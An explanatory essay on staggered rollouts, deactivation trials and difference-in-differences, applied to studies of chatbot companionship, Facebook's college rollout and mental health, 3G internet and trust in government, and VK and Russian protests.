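# Staggered Rollouts and Deactivation Experiments as Evidence on the Effects of Chatbots

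## The causal problem and the three research designs

Researchers use staggered rollouts and deactivation trials to find out how a product affects its users. In a staggered rollout, different groups get the product at different dates, so researchers can compare the groups that have it with those still waiting. In a deactivation trial, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using the product for a set time. Economists have used both methods to study social media, and some now use them to study chatbots, meaning any AI systems that people converse with. These include AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) cites estimates that over a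 billion people use large language models (the technology behind today's chatbots) and related tools.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can't establish whether chatbots make people more or less lonely, change their beliefs, or affect how much time they spend with friends. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and their reasons for choosing may themselves affect how lonely they are. This is called the selection problem, and *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of it. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters. Those with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it, and those who named companionship reported lower well-being. Having few friends could explain both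 the chatbot use and the lower well-being.

### Two year-long studies of AI companionship

Following the same people over time is an improvement, since it shows which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people whose social use had risen tended to report more isolation at the next survey. The second result came from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*,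 Dunn suggests that this is because social connection is a stable trait, which a chatbot would be slow to change. The single-question result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Even if the pattern is real, chatbot use may not be its cause. A depression that builds over eight months could raise isolation first, then chatbot use, then isolation again, which is the same sequence that Folk and Dunn found. They tracked life events such as break-ups and house moves, and Hedrih reports that these were not associated with later increases in chatbot use. But such a list would miss a friendship that gradually weakens or a job that slowly gets worse.

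Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier or more personal use at follow-up was associated with slightly lower well-being. The coefficients ranged from −0.06 to −0.08 standard deviations (SDs), and only two of the four were statistically significant. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread across people, and researchers often report effects as a share of it (SD effects) to compare results from different questionnaires. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The team interprets this as a sign that the chatbot displaces human company.

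The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, in-person time and well-being at the same time, so a bad month could have kept people at home, led them to use the chatbot more and lowered their mood. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end, once the model controlled for starting well-being and later use. Zhang and colleagues tried to get around the simultaneous measurement by simulating mid-year use as a mixture of the two surveys' measurements. The association stayed negative but weakened as the mixture gave more weight to the earlier survey. This would happen if low mood drives current use, but also if only recent use does harm. In addition, 63% of the original sample did not return, and those who did had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who did not. The team applied a statistical correction for this, but they acknowledge that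 it cannot remove bias from unobserved differences.

### What a treatment effect is

Neither study observes the same people without the chatbot. The treatment effect of a product on a person is the difference between what happens to that person with the product and what would have happened over the same period without it. Nobody can observe both, because a person takes only one path. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the other path as "counterfactual". Researchers therefore estimate average effects instead of individual ones, using one group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to another group.

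The selection problem can then be written as a sum:

*gap between users and non-users = average effect on users + gap that would have existed anyway*

If chatbot users score 0.8 points lower on well-being than non-users, chatbots could have caused all of that gap or none of it. Statistical controls can remove the part due to other differences between the two groups, but only as far as researchers can measure those differences. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde reanalysed a job-training programme that had a randomized evaluation, using the standard non-experimental methods of the day. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, his results differed systematically from the experimental ones. Economists responded by looking for situations in which something other than personal choice decides who gets a treatment. One such situation is a natural experiment, in which an event outside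 the researchers' control changes access for some people but not for comparable others.

### Three sources of a comparison group

In a staggered rollout, the comparison group consists of people who will get the product but do not have it yet. The classic case is Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another. Students at a college still waiting for Facebook were probably much like students at a college that had just got it, and they had not turned the product down. The order of the rollout can undermine this comparison. If a company starts with the richest or most enthusiastic institutions, outcomes in the early and late groups may already have been changing differently before the product arrived.

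A geographic phase-in is a staggered rollout in which the groups are places. For example, a mobile network might reach one region this year and another two years later. Residents of the regions not yet reached form the comparison group. Researchers compare whole populations, including both users and non-users, so it doesn't matter who within a region took up the product. The comparison also captures the effects that residents have on one another. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, give the same reason for randomizing entire schools or villages instead of individuals. However, networks tend to reach cities before villages, and the two differ in many ways that change over time.

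In a deactivation trial, researchers recruit people who already use a product and randomly assign some of them to stop, usually for pay. The others carry on as before and serve as the comparison group, so at the outset the two groups differ only by chance. Economists have run such trials on social media, and in 2026 researchers ran one that paid ChatGPT users to abstain. In many trials, researchers first ask each person's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up the product for a stated time. Such trials measure the effect of stopping among people with an established habit who agreed to take part. That effect is not simply the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who gives up a companion chatbot after a year may miss it badly, but that distress would not be evidence that starting to use it had helped.

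### A worked difference-in-differences

Researchers usually analyse rollouts by difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in an outcome in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular research design of its type. Suppose University A gives all its students a chatbot in January and University B does not. Both survey their students' well-being, on a scale from 0 to 10, in December and again in May. The estimated effect is the change in average well-being at University A minus the change at University B.

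| Average well-being (invented) | December | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A (chatbot in January) | 6.4 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| University B (no chatbot) | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| A minus B | −0.6 | −0.8 | **−0.2** |

A's students scored 0.6 points lower than B's before the chatbot arrived and 0.8 points lower in May, so comparing the two universities only in May would overstate its effect. Looking only at A would also overstate it, because A's scores fell by 0.3 points but B's also fell by 0.1, perhaps because of exams. Subtracting B's change from A's leaves an effect of −0.2 points, or −0.1 SD if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. This is an average over all of A's students, including any who never opened the chatbot.

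The −0.2 is a valid estimate of the chatbot's effect only if the assumption of parallel trends holds, meaning that average well-being at both universities would have changed by the same amount had neither received a chatbot. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two groups may start from different levels, but whatever makes them different must not also make them change differently. If A has harsher exams and its students' well-being would have dropped by 0.3 anyway, the true effect is zero, but the table looks the same. Researchers commonly check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence, so passing one is only weak evidence for parallel trends. They describe a more cautious alternative, which is to test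 whether the conclusion would still hold if the groups had diverged by as much as the worst divergence seen before the rollout.

The product must also have no effect before it arrives. This condition would fail if A's students changed their habits in December because they knew the product was coming. Nor can the product reach the comparison group, as it would if A's students shared their logins with friends at B.

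Difference-in-differences does not remove self-selection when people choose their own starting date. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined the method with statistical matching to study the language of people who took up companion chatbots. They found more focus on other people and more expression of emotion, but also more expression of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Someone who turns to a companion chatbot during a crisis is likely to change differently over time from a matched person who does not, even if the two looked alike the month before. This objection applies much less when the starting date is set by a university's purchase.

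When many groups get the product on different dates, the regression that economists long used for staggered rollouts can mislead. It compares newly treated groups with groups still waiting, but also with groups that got the product earlier. Roth and colleagues call the latter comparisons "forbidden". Suppose the harm from a chatbot grows with each term of use. The early adopters are then still declining when the next university joins, so the newcomer looks better off than it is when compared with them. In extreme cases, the estimate can have the opposite sign to every individual effect. Newer methods avoid this problem by using only groups without the product as comparisons.

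Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers, using both the old regression and two newer methods. The estimate changed sign in 12 to 15% of comparisons, often because of statistical noise. Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4% probability that the old method yields a statistically significant result of the wrong sign. Using the old regression is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an older rollout study. Parallel trends remains a concern because both old and new methods depend on it.

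### From the offer of payment to the effect of stopping

Randomization removes the need to assume parallel trends, but people do not always do what researchers ask. Suppose a trial recruits 1,000 daily users of an AI assistant and pays a random 500 to stop for four weeks. (These numbers are invented too.) In the paid group, 80% stop. In the comparison group, 10% also stop, because they go on holiday or let a subscription lapse. At the end, average well-being is 6.64 in the paid group and 6.50 in the comparison group.

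The difference of 0.14 points is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being in the paid group whether or not people complied. The first stage is how much the assignment changed behaviour: 80% minus 10%, or 70 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives the complier effect, the effect on people who stopped because of the assignment:

*0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20 points*

About 10% of the recruits would stop in either group, and about 20% would carry on in either group. The assignment changes nothing for these people, so they add nothing to the 0.14. All of it must come from the remaining 70%, so the average effect among them is 0.14 divided by 0.70, or 0.20.

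Comparing everyone who stopped with everyone who did not would bring back the selection problem because, as Athey and Imbens point out, people who fail to comply tend to differ systematically from people who do. For instance, the heaviest users may be the least able to stop.

The division is valid only if the assignment is random, changes the behavior of at least some people, and does not cause anyone to do the opposite of what they were asked. A recruit who would have quit unprompted but keeps using the chatbot out of irritation at the request would violate the last condition, although Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, shows that a small number of such people has little effect on the estimate.

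The most demanding condition is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the assignment affect the outcome only by changing use. Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, illustrate how it can fail with the American draft lottery, which economists have used to study how military service affects earnings. Some men whose lottery numbers put them at risk of being drafted may have left the country to avoid service, which could have changed their earnings even though they never served. In a deactivation trial, the most obvious concern is that the payment itself affects the outcome. If the payment alone raises everyone's mood in the paid group by 0.07 points, only the other 0.07 comes from stopping, and the true complier effect is 0.10, half the figure above. A similar error occurs if people who only cut down are counted as non-compliers, because the calculation then attributes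 their share of the change to those who stopped completely.

Even a valid complier effect applies only to people who stopped using the chatbot because they were paid to. It doesn't show how stopping would affect users so attached to a chatbot that no reasonable payment would persuade them to give it up, and concerns about dependence are often about these users.

Two other problems can distort the results of any of these designs. A spillover is an effect of one person's use, or abstention, on somebody else. If people who give up a chatbot start phoning friends in the comparison group, both groups become less lonely, and the measured difference understates the benefit of giving it up. Differential attrition is unequal dropout between the arms of a trial. If the people who miss their chatbot most drop out, the remaining abstainers will seem to be coping well, even if assignment was random.

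## The spread of Facebook across US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other American colleges over the next two years, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Students could join only with a verified email address from an admitted college, so access began on a definite date at each college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used these dates to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

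The researchers assembled Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges. They took the first 100 dates from earlier research and the rest from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges admitted so far. Students joined quickly, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile.

The mental health data came from the National College Health Assessment, a survey that the American College Health Association runs twice a year. Braghieri and colleagues used seventeen waves, from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. To protect the colleges' privacy, the association removed identifying details and supplied only the semester in which Facebook arrived at each college. The colleges fell into four launch groups: spring 2004, fall 2004, spring 2005 and fall 2005. When a college's survey and launch fell in the same semester, the team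 could not tell which came first, so they left those responses out of the main analysis.

The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the study estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival on everyone at a college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. Such peer effects are one reason its results may differ from those of trials that pay individuals to leave Facebook.

### The regression

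The team estimated this equation:

*Y(i,c,g,t) = α(g) + δ(t) + β × Facebook(g,t) + γ·X(i) + ψ·X(c) + ε(i,c,g,t)*

- *Y(i,c,g,t)* is the outcome for student *i*, who attends college *c* in launch group *g* and answers survey wave *t*.
- *α(g)* is a fixed level for each launch group. It absorbs lasting differences, such as higher distress at the colleges that got Facebook first. In the team's preferred version, every college has its own level.
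- *δ(t)* is a level for each survey wave. It absorbs anything that affects all students equally, such as a recession.
- *Facebook(g,t)* equals 1 if group *g* had Facebook at wave *t*, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient, *β*, is the estimated effect.
- *X(i)* and *X(c)* are characteristics of the student (such as age, sex, race and year in school) and of the college (its region). The coefficients *γ* and *ψ* adjust for them.
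- *ε(i,c,g,t)* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects regression because it has one set of fixed levels for groups and another for dates. With only two groups, two dates and no other characteristics, *β* is the same difference-in-differences as in the invented university example.

### Effects on mental health and academic work

The main outcome is an index of fifteen questions. Eight cover symptoms of depression, four cover other conditions such as anxiety and bulimia, and three cover diagnosis, therapy and medication for depression. Higher scores mean worse mental health. Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

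| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Index of poor mental health | +0.085 SD | 0.033 |
| Predicted depression | +2.3 percentage points (from 25%) | 0.9 |
| Predicted generalized anxiety disorder | +1.9 percentage points (from 16%) | 0.7 |
| How often students felt too depressed to function | +0.07 SD | 0.03 |
| Self-reported anxiety disorder | +0.07 SD | 0.03 |
| Self-reported depression | +0.04 SD | 0.03 |
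| Depression diagnosis in the past year | +0.02 SD | 0.02 |

Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reported that Facebook raised depression by 9% and generalized anxiety disorder by 12%. Both percentages come from Braghieri and colleagues' paper, but they are based on predicted rates. In 2022 the team gave 507 college students the old survey questions along with standard screening questionnaires for depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7). They calculated which combination of survey answers best predicted a positive screen, then applied that formula to the 2000–2008 students' answers. The 9% and 12% are the predicted increases divided by the predicted starting rates. Another prediction method in the paper's appendix gives similar percentage-point increases but higher starting rates of 42% and 33%, which would make the relative increases about 5% and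 7%.

The estimates for most of the individual questions were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the team corrected for testing fifteen outcomes at once. The index gives a clearer result because averaging reduces noise. The estimates for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts were small and not significant.

Facebook's arrival had larger effects on students whose age, sex, race and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness. Symptoms rose by 0.138 SD in the highest-risk fifth of students and by 0.068 SD in the lowest-risk fifth. Only the highest-risk fifth showed a significant increase in diagnosis and treatment for depression.

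Students also reported more harm to their academic work. The survey asked whether problems such as depression, stress and poor sleep had led to a lower grade, an incomplete course or a dropped one. An index of five of these problems rose by a statistically significant 0.067 SD. The estimates ranged from 0.033 SD (standard error 0.031) in the lowest-risk fifth of students to 0.121 SD (standard error 0.033) in the highest-risk fifth. The share of students who blamed depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder for such harm rose by three percentage points, from 13%. The estimated change in overall grades was small and imprecise, but the survey recorded grades too coarsely to detect modest effects.

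Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, dividing their estimated effect of 2.96 percentage points by a total rise of 12.15 points. The calculation assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same for fifteen years and that the effects do not accumulate. Their results cast doubt on the last assumption, so the 24% figure deserves little weight.

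### When earlier adopters become the comparison group

The older method, two-way fixed-effects regression, includes "forbidden" comparisons with earlier adopters, which can distort the result. For example, suppose early colleges get Facebook in semester 2 and late colleges get it in semester 3. Facebook raises a distress score by 1 point in its first semester at a college and by 3 points in its second. Without Facebook, distress would have risen by 1 point per semester everywhere.

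| Average distress (invented) | Semester 1 | Semester 2 | Semester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early colleges | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Late colleges | 18 | 19 | 21 |

Between semesters 1 and 2, distress rises by 2 points at the early colleges and by 1 point at the late colleges, which don't have Facebook yet. The difference of 1 point is the true effect. Between semesters 2 and 3, the late colleges get Facebook and their distress rises by 2 points. Distress at the early colleges rises by 3 points over the same period, because Facebook's effect there is growing. Using the early colleges as the comparison group gives 2 − 3 = −1, as if Facebook had reduced distress.

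If the two groups are equally large, the regression coefficient is the average of the two comparisons:

*(1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0*

The regression coefficient is zero, even though Facebook raised distress in every semester it was present, by about 1.7 points on average. If the second-semester effect were 4 points instead of 3, the coefficient would be −0.5. If the effect stayed at 1 point, the coefficient would correctly be 1.

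Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this problem by estimating a separate effect for each group at each date, which they call the group-time average treatment effect. For colleges that got Facebook in semester *g*, the effect in semester *t* is:

*ATT(g,t) = average outcome in semester t − average outcome in semester t without Facebook*

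Nobody observes the second term, so researchers estimate the effect by taking the group's change since the semester before its launch and subtracting the change over the same period at colleges still without Facebook. For the early colleges in semester 2, the estimate is (22 − 20) − (19 − 18) = 1.

In semester 3, every college has Facebook, so the method has no comparison group and gives no estimate. Suppose there were a third group, still without Facebook, with scores of 15, 16 and 17 in semesters 1, 2 and 3. The method would then correctly estimate the semester 3 effect as (25 − 20) − (17 − 15) = 3 at the early colleges and (21 − 19) − (17 − 16) = 1 at the late colleges.

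*Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) sets out different ways to combine these effects. Averaging within each group and then across the two equally large groups gives (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 points. Averaging by length of exposure gives 1 point for the first semester and 3 points for the second, which shows that the effect is growing.

The Facebook result holds up under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Their estimator gives an increase of 0.113 SD in poor mental health, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.203. Braghieri and colleagues also tried three other estimators designed for the same problem:

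| Estimator | Estimated effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.113 | 0.023 to 0.203 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.107 | 0.048 to 0.166 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.164 | 0.081 to 0.247 |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.075 | −0.069 to 0.218 |

These estimates do not adjust for student characteristics, so they are most comparable to the simplest version of the old regression, which gives 0.137 SD. Only the last interval includes zero. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's original estimator measures only the immediate effect of adoption, as they explain in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021). If the team used that version, an effect that grows over time would produce a smaller estimate. The last interval is also wide enough to include all the other estimates.

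Braghieri and colleagues could use the newer estimators only for the first two semesters after the launch semester, because the last launch group was getting Facebook by fall 2005 and no comparison group remained after that.

### Elite colleges came first

All these estimators still assume parallel trends. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if adoption dates are random, even the standard regression gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect. Facebook's adoption dates were far from random. In the spring 2004 group, 93% of colleges were in the top fifth for incoming students' test scores, compared with 7% in the fall 2005 group. Campus chatbot licences would raise the same concern if selective universities bought them first.

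Dean Eckles, a researcher who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, focused on the groups' different starting points in a critique on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Before Facebook existed, the spring 2004 group already scored about 0.09 SD worse on mental health than the fall 2005 group, a gap about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. Difference-in-differences allows groups to start at different levels, but Eckles asks why groups that differ so much should change by the same amount. For example, suppose distress starts at 20 points in the group that gets Facebook and 10 in the group that doesn't, and a stressful year raises both by 10%. Distress would rise by 2 points in the first group and 1 in the second, and the extra point would be counted as an effect of Facebook.

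The comparison between these two groups is important because it covers two full semesters in which one group had Facebook and the other did not. Eckles points out that the result loses statistical significance if either group is left out. Without the spring 2004 colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040). Without the fall 2005 colleges, it is almost unchanged at 0.084 SD but less precise (standard error 0.044).

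Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the spring 2004 group could bias the average effect downward, because its students had longer exposure and, by some measures, a higher risk of mental illness. Eckles accepted this as a point about the size of the average effect but said that a higher baseline risk is also a reason to doubt parallel trends. Both sides agreed that the difference between 0.059 and 0.085 could be due to chance.

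The team also allowed mental health trends to vary with characteristics related to the launch order. The estimate was 0.104 SD when trends could differ by the earlier mental health of a college's students, 0.071 SD when they could differ by region, and 0.078 SD when they could differ by selectivity. All three are similar to the original estimate, but the 95% intervals for the region and selectivity versions just include zero. The team could measure selectivity only for each launch group as a whole, because the data did not identify individual colleges.

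### Trends before Facebook arrived

An event study can test whether the groups were already diverging before launch. Researchers estimate a separate coefficient for each semester before and after launch, rather than one effect for the whole period after it, and use the semester just before launch as the baseline. If colleges about to get Facebook were already getting worse relative to others, the earlier coefficients would be below zero and rise towards zero.

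Braghieri and colleagues estimated coefficients for up to eight semesters before launch. These were all close to zero with no visible trend, under both the old regression and the newer estimators. After launch, the estimated effect grew under the newer estimators.

This supports parallel trends, but not strongly. In the comments under his post, Eckles noted that the intervals around the earlier coefficients are wide enough to allow considerable bias. He suggested adding the more cautious kind of test that Roth and colleagues describe. An event study also cannot detect a divergence that starts with the rollout. One commenter pointed to the 2004 presidential election, which may have affected students at elite colleges differently. Eckles also suggested that these students may have taken up other internet services sooner.

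In the same comments, Eckles quoted the economist Scott Cunningham, who argued that a researcher using the older method five years earlier would have found no effect. That is true of the old regression's event study, which is fairly flat after launch, but the regression's single overall estimate was positive and significant in all four of the team's main versions.

The team best addresses concerns about parallel trends by comparing students at the same college in the same survey wave. In early spring 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had had access to Facebook for more than three semesters and a first-year student for only one. Each additional semester of access was associated with a 0.024 SD increase in poor mental health (standard error 0.005), which differences in trends between colleges cannot explain.

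The regression adjusts for the usual difference between seniors and first-years, so the estimate depends on whether that difference widened as Facebook became established. The comparison still assumes that the difference would not have widened at the early colleges without Facebook. A worse job market for seniors at those colleges, for example, could have widened it and made the estimate wrong.

### Social comparison as the explanation

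Braghieri and colleagues argue that Facebook harmed students mainly by showing them a flattering selection of their classmates' lives, which led them to judge their own lives to be worse. The survey had no questions about envy or comparison, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

If the explanation is right, Facebook should do more harm to students who have reason to feel worse off than their peers. The team looked at students who lived off campus, were not in a fraternity or sorority, had credit card debt, worked for pay or were overweight. The estimated effect was larger for each group, but the difference was statistically significant only for living off campus, having credit card debt and an index combining all five characteristics. These students could have been more vulnerable for other reasons, such as loneliness or money worries. Adjusting for their predicted risk of mental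 illness made little difference, but the prediction used only characteristics such as age, sex, race and height.

Facebook also changed what students believed about one another. After it arrived, the share who thought the typical student drank alcohol daily rose by 4.3 percentage points (standard error 1.1), from 38%. Students' reports of their own drinking did not change significantly, and only about 4% had been drinking on at least 20 days a month. Beliefs about illegal drug use did not change significantly either. This fits the explanation that students judged their peers by what they saw on Facebook, because drinking was common on profiles at the time and drug use was rare.

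These results are good evidence that students drew conclusions about their classmates from Facebook, but they do not show that those conclusions made anyone depressed. The team found only weak evidence that beliefs became less accurate overall. One of three measures got significantly worse, and the other two barely changed.

Distraction is another possible explanation. The share of students who said the internet or computer games were a problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 52%. The increase was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval extends to about 5 points, so distraction could still have played a part. Social comparison is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that mental health got worse.

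### The early product and the survey

The Facebook of 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effects of later features, including the algorithmic feed, video and news pages. They argue that the study is still relevant because people continue to use social media to look at selected details of their acquaintances' lives. This argument depends on social comparison having caused the harm. If distraction caused it, the results would apply more to products that compete for attention than to those that display other people's lives. The 0.085 SD estimate is a poor guide to the effects of chatbots, which do not show users their classmates' profiles.

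Students reported their own symptoms, but doctors also rely heavily on patients' descriptions when they diagnose depression, and the index correlated fairly well with the standard screening questionnaires (0.66 for depression and 0.61 for anxiety). A more serious concern is that Facebook may have made students more willing to admit to problems. However, students were no more likely to answer mental health questions after it arrived, and they did not report more eating disorders or sexual assaults, which also carry stigma.

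Physical health is a further check because a general increase in complaints should affect it too. The estimated effect on physical health was 0.032 SD (standard error 0.032), less than half the effect on mental health, but the difference between the two was only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. Most questions covered the past school year, so a student who answered soon after Facebook arrived was partly describing the months before it. This would make the early effects look smaller than they were and could explain some of the apparent growth in the effects over time.

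Colleges chose whether to take part in each wave of the survey, and many took part only occasionally. In the waves with response-rate data, an average of 37% of invited students replied. Facebook's arrival did not noticeably change the age, sex or race of those who responded, but the mix of colleges affected the estimate, which fell from 0.124 to 0.085 SD when the model used a fixed effect for each college instead of one for each launch group.

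That adjustment accounts for lasting differences between colleges, but it leaves fewer colleges that provide evidence of change. In their appendix, Braghieri and colleagues report 224 colleges with responses from before Facebook arrived and 318 with responses from afterwards, while the main regression includes 420 colleges. These counts imply that only about 120 colleges had responses from both periods, which are needed to observe how mental health at a college changed when Facebook arrived.

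## Internet and social media arriving region by region

Broadband, mobile internet and some social networks reached certain places years before others, much as Facebook reached some colleges first. Researchers can match each place's arrival date to local votes, protests, hospital admissions or survey answers. The order was again not random, because telecoms companies usually start where many people will pay for a connection.

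### Instruments in place of random assignment

One solution is to find an instrument, a cause of early arrival that has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a town near an old telephone exchange may get broadband early because the cable to it is short. If living near an exchange affects mental health in no other way, as the exclusion restriction requires, researchers can use distance in place of random assignment.

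Researchers then divide the difference in outcomes by the first stage, as in a deactivation trial. Suppose broadband coverage is 20 percentage points higher in towns near an exchange than in distant towns, and yearly psychiatric admissions have risen by 1 more per 1,000 residents in the near towns than in the distant ones (invented numbers). The effect of full coverage is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 additional yearly admissions per 1,000 residents. The compliers here are places whose coverage depended on their distance from an exchange.

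The instrument must also have a strong effect on access. If coverage differed by only 1 point instead of 20, a small chance difference in admissions would produce a very large estimated effect. Researchers measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should exceed 10.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

3G was the first generation of mobile network that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined yearly maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They calculated the share of residents with 3G coverage in each of 2,232 regions, and used difference-in-differences to test whether confidence in government fell more where coverage grew more.

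Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people who had confidence in their national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region grew by 39 points over the decade, so the typical effect was about 2.5 points (0.39 × 6.3), from an average of 51%. The share who thought corruption was widespread in government rose by 1.4 points, from 77%.

The main threat is that regions may have got 3G when confidence was already falling for other reasons. Guriev and colleagues compared regions of the same country in the same year, which removes the influence of national scandals and recessions. The effect shrank but remained significant for five of their six measures, and the following year's coverage did not predict the current year's confidence. They also studied 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. Approval fell after the jump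 and showed no clear trend before it, including under an estimator designed for staggered adoption. However, the team calculated that this test could reliably detect an earlier decline only if it exceeded about 1.9 points a year, half the estimated effect.

As a further check, the team used lightning frequency as an instrument for 3G coverage. Lightning damages mobile equipment, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent strikes, especially in poorer countries. In those countries, the team estimated with this instrument that full coverage lowered an index of government approval by 33 points out of 100, compared with 12 points under the ordinary method.

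The larger figure would be impossible if 3G affected only the people who had it, because more than 100% of them would have had to change their minds. The team argues that connected people pass on what they learn to many others, which is plausible where few people have smartphones. But lightning also damages older mobile networks and other electronics, so it may affect opinion in ways unrelated to 3G. The lightning results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

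The team found a matching change in votes across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries. The average district's growth in 3G coverage lowered the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populist parties gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

### The Russian network VK and the protests of 2011

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied VK, a social network similar to Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each of the first accounts himself. The students' friends and relatives at home had a reason to join, so VK grew faster in the students' home cities.

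The instrument is the number of students from each city who were born within two years of Durov and attended his university. Because cities that send many students to St Petersburg may differ from other cities in wealth, education or politics, the team controlled for the number of students in the age groups just above and just below Durov's. The remaining variation comes from whether a city happened to send more students in the years that mattered for VK. Nearly every city sent fewer than 40 per age group, so chance could easily change the numbers.

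The sample covered 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and St Petersburg. The team counted each city's active VK users in the summer of 2011 and recorded whether it had a protest on the weekend of 10–11 December, after reports of fraud in the parliamentary election. About 13% of the cities did. The team estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 18 points) and the number of protesters by 19%. The number of VK users in 2011 did not predict which cities had held protests before VK existed.

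VK also raised support for the government. The ruling party's share of the 2011 vote was about 2.6 points higher with 10% more VK users, and surveys taken shortly before the election showed a similar pattern. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK caused protests mainly by making them easier to organise rather than by turning people against the government.

Three years later, the instrument turned out to be more fragile than it had seemed. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. This had distorted two control variables, each city's distance from Moscow and from St Petersburg. Once they corrected both, Durov's fellow students hardly predicted VK use at all. The F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7, and the first stage fell from 0.132 to 0.029. The relationship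 between student numbers and protests barely changed, so the effect of VK, which is one divided by the other, became absurdly large:

*before: 0.062 ÷ 0.132 = 0.47*

*after: 0.059 ÷ 0.0287 = 2.06*

The second figure would mean that a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by about 20 percentage points. Its confidence interval included every value the team tested.

The team blames a technical problem, the almost perfect correlation (0.98) between the two corrected distances. When they used only the distance to St Petersburg, or replaced both distances with driving distances, the first stage recovered, and they report that their conclusions still hold. Adding random noise to one of the distances also restored the original result.

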